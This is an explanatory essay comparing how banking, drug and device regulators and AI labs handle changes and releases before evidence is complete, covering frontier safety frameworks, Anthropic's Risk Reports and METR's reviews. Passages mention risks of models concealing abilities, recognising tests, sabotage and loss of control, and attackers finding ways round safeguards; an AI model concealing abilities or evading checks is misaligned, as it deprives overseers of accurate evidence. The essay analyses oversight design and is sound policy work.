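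CrowdStrike kept the separate route and strengthened it. It now tests every new file, including tests that use a non-wildcard value in each field, and the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. New files go to larger and larger groups of computers, with a wait at each stage, and customers can choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

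### How European banks classify changes to their risk models

Large European banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. The riskier the loans appear, the more capital the bank must hold against losses, so a bank saves money when a model change makes its loans look safer. Delegated Regulation 529/2014, an EU rule, therefore sorts model changes into three classes by when the bank must tell the supervisor about them.

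By 2026 too many changes were in the top class. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts these rules, banks' applications had strained supervisors and left them little time to investigate problems the banks had not raised. Some approvals had taken several years, which delayed corrections to faulty models. The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) contains a draft revision that would put fewer changes in the top class. The draft went to the European Commission for endorsement.

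The thresholds in the draft refer to risk-weighted exposure, which is the amount a bank has lent, adjusted for risk.

| Class | Reduction in risk-weighted exposure | Other changes in this class | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 15% or more for the loans the model covers, or 1.5% or more for the whole group | Fundamental redesigns, whatever their effect | Get permission first |
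| Prior notice | 5% or more for the loans the model covers | A list of important changes | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
| Later notice | Less than 5% | Everything else | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Any threshold gives a bank a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a bank makes four successive changes, each cutting the model's risk-weighted exposure by 4.9%. The total reduction is 1 − 0.951⁴, or about 18%, which is above the 15% threshold. But none of the changes reaches the 5% threshold, so the supervisor might not hear of them until afterwards.

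The draft forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones. Modifications of the same kind count as one change, as do different modifications made at the same time. A bank that is unsure which class a change belongs to must choose the higher one. These rules address the obvious forms of evasion, but a bank may have honest reasons to make four different modifications in four different years. The supervisor can then protect itself only by tracking how the changes add up.

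The EBA also considered classifying changes by their measured effect alone. That would have removed about 70% of the changes from the top class. The EBA thought this went too far, partly because a fundamental change may have little effect now and a large one at another stage of the business cycle. A bank that redesigns its model in a boom cannot measure what the new model will do in a recession, so the draft still requires permission for redesigns. EBA (2026) expects most routine maintenance to need only notification.

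The draft also covers changes to a bank's own checks on its models. The bank must tell the supervisor before it drops a test or lowers a pass mark, but it can report later if it makes its tests stricter.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has found a way to make the threshold matter less. In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that from 1 October banks could start using a materially changed model shortly after filing a complete application, provided their internal control staff confirmed that it met the rules. But until the ECB has investigated the model on site, the bank's risk weights cannot fall below 98% of their current level. A bank whose new model would cut them by 10% therefore gets only a fifth of the benefit at first. This limit reduces what a bank can gain from an over-optimistic model and gives it a reason to want the investigation. In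 sensitive cases, the ECB can still make the bank wait for the result before using the model.

The ECB carried out 74 such investigations in 2025, more than 90% of them in response to requests from banks. At most seven covered models that the ECB had chosen itself. Under the new system, it plans to send its investigators where it sees the greatest risk.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

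Companies can often improve medical devices that contain AI by retraining the AI on new data, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the regulator. The FDA now lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned changes, set out how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

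IMVARIA, which makes diagnostic software, used such a plan to update Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise a serious scarring disease of the lungs. The first version analysed only CT scans, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the same targets as the first and perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original.

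*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and new versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The new version recognised 44.6% of the patients with the disease, against 41.0% for the original, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, against 86.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The new version therefore passed, although the study did not establish that it was better.

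This is a stronger argument than Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically indistinguishable, because the device maker decided beforehand how large a loss would matter. The researchers also describe the FDA's framework as comparing each update with the version the agency originally authorised. If companies do this, small losses cannot add up unnoticed. However, ten points is a wide margin for a device that recognises only 41% of cases, and a company that tests update after update on the same patients may select updates that happen to suit those patients.

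A plan can cover only the changes that its authors foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on introducing the same mechanism in EU device law, notes that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict their changes when they apply. The EU's AI Act already requires no new assessment for changes that the maker defined in advance. But according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague plan could become a general permission to change the product.

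An AI lab could write a good plan for a new safety filter or a cheaper way of running an existing model, because it knows what should stay the same and can test whether it does. It would struggle to write one for its next large training run, which is meant to produce abilities the current model lacks.

### When an AI lab runs its full evaluations

Frontier safety frameworks also need a rule for which models get the full set of dangerous-capability evaluations. The early ones mostly relied on effective compute, which measures the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Anthropic's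 version of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation.

Triggers like these are fairly easy to apply, and a lab can plan its evaluations around them. But effective compute, like the number of changed lines at Prime Video, measures the size of a change and not its danger. A modest amount of extra training in biology or hacking could matter more than a large amount of general training. The time limits in two of the frameworks partly make up for this weakness.

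OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models that the company plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance what its systems can do, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It also covers smaller updates if their abilities turn out to have increased unexpectedly. Including these updates is sensible, but it shows the basic difficulty with sorting by risk, because OpenAI has to test an update to learn whether its abilities have increased.

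A lab can run quick tests on every model and use the results to decide which ones need slower studies. The quick tests need to be sensitive enough to catch most of the dangerous models. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Opus 5 only automated biology tests, but those tests could not sort the models on their own because they did not distinguish Opus 5 from Mythos 5.

The wording of the frameworks also leaves labs a good deal of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most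 used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

These scores reflect what the companies have written down, and a company may be more careful in practice. But if the boundary between two tiers is vague, people who want to release a model can more easily argue that it belongs in the lower one. Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so a model could move into a lower tier just because a rival had released something equally dangerous.

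Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. A rule like the European one for banks would help. If labs had to announce beforehand that they were dropping a test or raising a danger threshold, outsiders would at least have a chance to object.

### Applying strict safeguards before the tests are conclusive

Most fast tracks give a change lighter treatment unless someone finds a reason for concern, but in 2025 two AI labs applied stricter safeguards to models they were unsure about. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stronger defences against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections but, unlike with earlier models,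 it could not clearly rule this out. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The case for doing this depends on what the safeguards cost and how well they work. Let *q* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected harm from a dangerous model without safeguards, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost, including the legitimate requests they block. Applying them before the tests are conclusive is worthwhile on average when

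*C* < *q* × *e* × *L*

If *L* is very large, even a small *q* is enough. A lab can also remove the safeguards later if the tests turn out well, but it cannot undo a biological attack.

Under the precautionary default, a lab starts with strict safeguards, so it has a reason to finish the tests that could justify relaxing them. If it started with light safeguards and strengthened them only when tests found a danger, it could carry on as before during any delay. Starting strict is also useful for the models that are hardest to sort by risk, because inconclusive results do less harm when users already have the more protected version.

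But a lab can apply only the safeguards it has, and *e* may be lower than it thinks. Strict protections for one level of danger may also be inadequate for the next. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as the previous Opus model, so a mistake about the lower of Anthropic's two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons would have mattered little. A mistake about the higher level could still have been serious, and Anthropic had skipped the expert exercises for that level.

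Filters on a public product do not help much if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour while staff use it inside the lab. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, were far less developed than other safeguards. They also found that most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they could apply. If a lab's tests for that risk are inconclusive, it may have no stricter safeguards to switch on.

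## Releasing first and completing the evidence later

When a lab is unsure about a model and releases it under strict safeguards, it still has tests to finish afterwards. Drug regulators have faced a similar situation since the early 1990s, when the FDA began letting some medicines go on sale before their final trials were complete. This kind of conditional release has three parts. A provisional standard sets how much evidence the product needs before people may use it. A duty to confirm requires the maker to deliver the rest by a set date. The third part is a consequence for bad or missing evidence, usually that the product comes off the market.

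Without a provisional standard, makers could justify releasing anything by promising to test it later. If they have no duty to run those tests, a provisional approval becomes permanent. And if nothing happens when the evidence fails, they have little reason to hurry a trial that can only hurt their sales.

Some arithmetic shows how much the last two parts matter. Let *p* be the chance that a drug works, *B* its yearly benefit if it does, and *H* the yearly harm if it does not, counting side effects and the better treatments patients went without. Finishing the trial before release would take *T* years. If the company sells first, the trial finishes *D* years late, and the regulator then needs *W* years to remove a failed drug. Selling first is better on average when

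*p* × *B* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *H* × (*T* + *D* + *W*)

The benefit side includes only *T*, because after *T* years patients would have had a good drug anyway. Delays add only to the harm side. Suppose *p* is 60% and *T* is four years. With no delays, selling first is worthwhile if the yearly harm is less than 1.5 times the yearly benefit. If the trial runs three years late and removing the drug takes another four, the limit falls to about 0.55 times the yearly benefit. The formula assumes that the trial would have finished on time if sales had depended on it, which is plausible because the company would have earned nothing until then.

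### Approving drugs on a stand-in measure

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after people with AIDS protested that they could not wait years for trials that counted deaths. A drug can qualify if it treats a serious condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory result or similar measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would notice. Early HIV drugs were judged by the number of certain immune cells in the blood, and cancer drugs are often judged by the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company does not pursue it diligently.

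Tumours can shrink within months, while a difference in survival may take years to appear, so using shrinkage as a surrogate for survival saves a lot of time. But surrogates can mislead, as they did with heart drugs in the 1980s. Doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but that patients taking them died at a higher rate than patients who weren't.

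### Late trials and weak confirmation

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined all 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval since the programme began. Its report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, found that 104 of them had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of these were recent approvals with time left, but 35 had a trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, and one was almost twelve. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials between 2018 and 2021.

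Most companies were therefore not late, but a trial can finish on time and still not settle whether the drug helps patients. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through this route between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still pending. Only 20 of the 46 had been shown in a confirmatory trial to lengthen survival or improve quality of life.

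At least nine of the 29 conversions must therefore have gone ahead without such a benefit. The FDA often accepted a second surrogate instead, most commonly the time before the cancer grew or the patient died. A duty to confirm means less if the confirming evidence is the same kind as before. Defenders of this practice can reasonably reply that patients value a delay in their disease, and that survival is hard to measure when people in the comparison group switch to the new drug. The study did find one clear improvement, as the typical time to withdraw a failed drug fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

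### Twelve years of Makena

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows what happens when consequences come slowly. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women. About 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The surrogate was the length of the pregnancy, which the FDA thought reasonably likely to predict healthier babies.

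The confirmatory trial had already begun in 2009, but it took until 2018 to finish. Selling the drug first had made it harder to collect the evidence that its sale depended on, because few pregnant women will accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo once a drug is the usual treatment. The investigators had to find most of their 1,700 participants in Russia and Ukraine. The drug neither reduced early births nor improved the babies' health.

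An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019, and a year later FDA staff formally proposed it. The manufacturer, Covis, asked for a hearing, as the law allowed. It argued that women in the first trial had been at higher risk than those in the second, so the drug might still help some American patients. The argument was plausible, but Covis had no trial to support it. At the hearing in October 2022, the panel voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for twelve years, about four of them after the second trial had failed.

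### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which strengthened the duty to complete confirmatory trials and the consequences of failing to do so. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the trial's conditions by the date of approval, and these can include an enrolment target and a completion date. Companies must report progress every six months instead of once a year, and failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now an offence. The FDA no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that kept Makena on sale before it can remove a drug. It must still explain its reasons, take public comments, and let the company appeal in writing and meet a senior official.

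There was already evidence that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. FDA cancer specialists reported in *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* (Fashoyin-Aje, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) that failed cancer drugs took a median of 3.8 years to leave the market if the trial was under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it was not. Companies that start early may be better organised in other ways too, so the trial's timing probably does not explain the whole difference.

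The first drug to go through the new removal procedure was Pepaxto, a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients who took it in the confirmatory trial appeared to die sooner than those on the comparison drug. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it seven months later, in February 2024. For Makena, the same step had taken thirty months. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the US in 2021, so the new procedure has not yet been tested against a company with a large income at stake. The effect on trials will take longer to see. In the study by Liu and colleagues, recent conversions typically took 3.6 years, so drugs approved just after the reform did not start reaching that point until the second half of 2026.

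### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA introduced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which is separate from accelerated approval but easily confused with it. The agency promises voucher holders a decision within one to two months of a complete application, instead of ten to twelve. It gives the vouchers to products that serve what it regards as national priorities, such as meeting an unmet medical need, lowering prices or manufacturing in the US. Companies submit parts of the file early, and a group of senior officials discusses the application in a single meeting.

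A voucher changes the speed of the review but not the legal standard of evidence. But the FDA said a voucher product could also receive accelerated approval if it qualified. Reviewers would then have a month or two to judge whether a surrogate endpoint was good enough, which is often the most contested question in the application.

The FDA named the first nine recipients in October 2025 and made its first approval under the scheme that December, for an established antibiotic now made in the US. In April 2026 it approved orforglipron, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. But in February 2026 it declined to approve another voucher drug, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, until a further trial had reported. Bitopertin is meant to treat a disease that makes sunlight painful, and the company had asked for accelerated approval because the drug lowered a harmful substance in the blood. The FDA declined because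 the fall in that substance had not clearly tracked how much sunlight patients could bear. The refusal is a good sign for the provisional standard, though it is only one case.

Critics object that Congress created the FDA's earlier voucher programmes by law but never authorised this one. They also worry about political influence, since some vouchers went to companies that had just agreed price cuts with the White House. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer reviews, retired in December 2025, a few weeks after taking charge of its drug centre. Newspapers reported that he had questioned the scheme's legality and speed. Nobody can yet tell whether voucher drugs are less safe, because the studies that linked approvals near a deadline to later safety problems followed drugs for years, and the first voucher products have been on sale under the scheme for only months.

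### Using a bank model before anyone has validated it

Banks sometimes face the same choice with their mathematical models, which independent staff are supposed to validate before use. From 2011, the main American rules on this came from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and known as SR 11-7. It allowed for cases where a bank could not complete the necessary validation before using a model, because it had too little data or because there were no market prices to compare with the model's. The bank then had to document this, tell the model's users and senior managers, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls, such as capping the amounts traded using the model or adding a safety margin to its estimates. If validation found serious faults, the bank was to bar the model or allow its use only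 within very tight limits until staff had fixed them.

The guidance allowed banks to go ahead early for two reasons, both of which concern evidence that does not exist yet. A shortage of validators was not one of them, so a backlog alone did not make a bank's overdue models a permitted exception. The guidance also called for internal auditors to check whether validations happened on time and whether the controls on a model matched the weaknesses in its validation. It set no general deadline for completing a late validation.

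The federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with guidance that gives banks more room to fit their checks to each model's risk and excludes generative AI. Such guidance does not have the force of law, so the consequence for a bank with overdue validations depends heavily on how hard its examiners press. The European Central Bank's limit on early capital savings is firmer in this respect because it gives the bank a reason to want the check done.

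### AI models that arrived before their safety documents

In AI, the public first noticed missing evidence when companies released models without documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. The first version of the card was six pages long and contained little about dangerous-capability tests. That August, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise from a 2024 international summit in Seoul, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

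Google may well have had its test results in March, even though it published the document late. But outsiders could not check this, and three weeks is a long wait when people could use the product from the first day.

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing its system cards with its models, but the deeper analysis came afterwards. The company had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 because, as Anthropic (2026) explained, it was becoming harder to rule out that a model could automate entry-level research. It released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published the sabotage report on 10 February. METR (2026) reviewed the original report and a revised version it received on 3 March, and published its review on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

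METR's May review of a second document on the same model shows how evidence gathered after a release can support a safety claim. The document, Anthropic's February Risk Report, argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". But METR accepted the conclusion because by then its own evaluations supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. This favourable evidence came three months after the release, however, and the absence of public reports would have been much less reassuring if the danger had been something that happened inside a lab.

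### What California requires on release day

Since January 2026, publishing a model's documentation late can also be illegal. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

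A company in Google's position in March 2025 would now find it harder to publish its model card three weeks late. Calling a release experimental might still help, because the law does not count giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it as a release. That exception probably does not cover a preview open to millions of users.

SB 53 is much less demanding about the evidence itself. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, but the law sets no minimum amount of testing that a framework must require. A lab could truthfully report on release day that it had run a few automated tests and found the result inconclusive, and the law would not require it to gather confirmatory evidence on that model later. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule, but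 they send these summaries to the state's emergency services office rather than to the public.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone beyond what the law requires by regularly publishing an account of the combined risk from all its models. It first tried this in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models in use that summer and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic made the reports a requirement in February 2026, in the same revision of its safety framework that dropped its pause commitment. It said the first required report weighed what its models could do against the measures it had in place.

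Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication and includes every model publicly available on that date. It also includes models used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly higher risks, from misalignment or automated research, than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research with full autonomy is included automatically.

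Anthropic can release a new model before its next Risk Report. If it considers the model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis. For an internal model that it judges significantly riskier than the earlier ones, it must do so within 30 days of making that judgement. The analysis usually appears in the system card, which can rely on the last Risk Report. For example, when Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 as low, it referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

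This rule allows the same drift as the chains of medical devices, because an analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis and each new release can become the reference for the next. The regular reports partly compensate for this because they must assess the absolute level of risk, not only the change since the previous model.

Inside Anthropic, specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for further development or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, see the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

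### When outsiders have to review a Risk Report

An outside review is compulsory if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. As with Opus 5, the company considers whether its models could replace its researchers and whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is based on the actual pace, so even if AI sped research up dramatically, the threshold would not be crossed if other factors slowed it down by as much.

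That reading makes sense because the company wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. But it makes outside review compulsory only after Anthropic has made a judgement on which outsiders such as Mowshowitz already disagree with it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, complain that the conditions for review are narrow and that the company is "grading its own homework". They still came to see the reports as a real gain, partly because no other leading AI company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

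Anthropic has invited more review than its policy requires, though on varying terms. In a compulsory review, the reviewer gets a report with almost no redactions, has 30 days to comment and may publish anything that is not confidential. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter arrangement for one part of the August report. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has since begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

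METR has also tried periodic external assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during one month. This provided a view across companies that no lab could produce alone, but it was a pilot, and each company chose to take part.

### The August report and what happened around it

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, the section on misalignment alone rests on eight numbered claims. The company argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It then lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

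The report covered Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and no system card had described. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how far models could stand in for the company's own researchers. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release the model and was not broadly slowing its development work. Without a periodic report, the public would probably have learned very little about a model that was in some respects stronger than anything on sale.

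The report also disclosed a failure unrelated to any one launch. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even careful testing of a new model before release would not have revealed this.

Here is how the report and its reviews fell among that year's releases:

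| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Coverage date of the report |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 |
| 20 October | METR researchers publish their review of the misalignment section |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research |
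| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 |

METR wrote in November that the July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By then, 113 days had passed since the coverage date and three newer models were in use. A fourth followed four days later.

### Periodic reports or a report for each launch

The case for periodic reports is that the danger at any moment comes from everything a lab is running, including its internal models, its monitoring and its staff's habits. A launch changes only one part of this, sometimes a small one. Many of the relevant failures, like the missing filters, affect several models or happen between launches. A fixed schedule also gives the authors time to think. Anthropic wants its Risk Reports to be more thorough than its system cards, and it moved the coverage date back by up to a month so that the authors could avoid last-minute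 changes.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full evaluation every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that it wanted to avoid rushed work that would understate what its models could do. Sceptics may object that Anthropic relaxed the deadline after missing it, but spending three more days on drawing out a model's full capabilities was probably more useful than finishing on time.

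The case against releasing first is that a Risk Report appears only after the company has made the decisions it covers. By then, people are using the models, customers have built products on them, and admitting a mistake is harder. The policy does make some use of the delay. It requires Anthropic to look back at any significant internal model it began using between reports and consider whether that decision still seems reasonable, although Anthropic is judging its own decision.

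An organisation can combine the two kinds of document, with a short analysis at each launch and a fuller account every few months. Anthropic does roughly this, which supplies the first two parts of a conditional release, although the provisional standard is loose. The third part is missing, because the company's policy does not specify what rating, or what disagreement from a reviewer, would require it to restrict a model already in use. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and carried on much as before, which may have been the right response to a low risk.

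Withdrawing the model may also achieve little when versions change every ten weeks, because by the time a finding about one version arrives, most users have usually moved to the next. The FDA could at least take Makena off the market. For an AI lab, a failed confirmation would also have to count against the successor. The lab could, for example, keep the newer model under the stricter safeguards until it had shown that the model did not have the same fault.

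## Limiting who gets the product while evidence is gathered

A company that sells a product before finishing its tests can limit the damage from a mistake by starting with a small group of users. In this staged release, the company adds users as evidence accumulates and withdraws the product if something goes wrong. Early users also do things testers never thought of, which provides evidence the company could not easily have produced itself.

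### How a canary release works

Software engineers call the first stage a canary release, after the canaries miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas. Suppose a video service handles a million requests an hour, of which 0.5% normally fail. Its engineers install a new version on a few servers and send them 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 requests an hour. They send another 1% to a comparison group of freshly started servers running the old version. They use fresh servers for the comparison, rather than the rest of the service, because servers that have run for weeks behave differently from new ones even with the same software.

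Before starting, the engineers choose a signal to measure and a threshold for stopping. Here the signal is the number of failed requests, which should be about 50 an hour with the old version. If two groups ran identical software, their hourly failure counts would still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(50 + 50), or 10. The engineers will stop if the canary has at least 30 more failures in an hour than the comparison group, which should happen by chance about once in 700 hours.

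If the new version doubles the failure rate, the canary has about a 95% chance of crossing the threshold in its first hour. If it does, the engineers roll back the release by sending the traffic back to the old version. About 50 extra requests have failed by then, compared with 5,000 if they had released the new version to everyone. If the canary stays below the threshold, they raise its share of the traffic to 5%, then 25%, and so on.

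Smaller faults take longer to detect. A version that fails 0.55% of the time produces only five extra failures an hour, too few for the engineers to tell from chance. Over *n* hours the expected difference grows to 5*n*, while the threshold grows to 30√*n* if they keep it at three standard deviations. The two are equal after 36 hours. By contrast, CrowdStrike's 2024 update crashed computers as soon as it tried to read a missing value, and a canary release reveals that kind of fault within minutes.

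### How many uses it takes to see a fault

Some faults are so rare that a small group of users may never meet them. If a fault occurs with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing it, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, this takes about 3/*p* uses, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A fault that occurs once in a million uses takes about three million uses to have a 95% chance of appearing.

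| Fault occurs once in | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time needed at 10,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 uses | 300 | 43 minutes |
| 10,000 uses | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 million uses | 3 million | 300 days |

If the company in this example widened access after a week, it would have had only a 7% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault. If the product then grew to ten million uses a day, the fault would occur about ten times a day.

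After *n* uses without a failure in the first stage of a release, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Even that assumes that early users resemble later ones and that somebody notices every failure. If staff notice only one failure in ten, they need ten times as many uses to support the same claim.

### Hazards that a small release will miss

Adding users does not help detect harm that takes time to develop. If a drug damages the liver after a year of treatment, giving it to a million patients for a month will not reveal the damage. A first stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear, which is rarely practical for a product with a new version every few weeks.

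The formula also assumes that faults occur by chance, but attackers look for them. An ordinary user might stumble on a way around an AI model's safeguards once in a hundred million conversations, while an attacker who tries thousands of carefully chosen prompts can find one on the first day. Companies usually give early access to people they trust, who are the least likely to try this, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

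Irreversible harm raises a different problem, because a staged release reveals faults by letting them happen to some users. This is acceptable when the fault is a frozen video, and the harm usually grows with the number of viewers. But if the product gives serious help with a biological weapon, one user may be enough to cause irreversible harm. Rolling back the release would stop other people from getting the same help, but the first user would still have what they had learned.

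A first stage also produces no evidence if nobody uses the part of the product that needs testing. Knight Capital installed its new trading code in stages over several days, but the code had no orders to handle until the stock exchange's programme opened on the morning of 1 August, so the firm took on all the risk at once.

Staged release is therefore best at finding faults that are common, quick to appear, easy to notice and reversible. Many ordinary software faults fit this description. So do some faults in AI models, such as a tendency to refuse harmless requests, but most of the dangers that labs test for before release do not.

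### The UK's financial sandbox

In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox, where firms can test a new financial product on real customers under supervision. A firm must show that its idea is new, could benefit consumers and needs a live test. The FCA then agrees the terms with the firm, including how many customers may take part, how the firm will protect them and how long the test will last.

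The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds of its regulatory sandbox, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017). It required firms testing money transfers in digital currencies to refund any money that went missing. In tests of automated financial advice, human advisers checked the output. Every firm also needed a plan for closing its test early without harming customers.

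These terms protect the customers in the test, but the results are weaker evidence of how later customers will fare. If 300 customers take part and none suffers harm, the rate of harm could still be nearly one in 100. A test of a few months also cannot show whether an investment product will do badly in the next recession.

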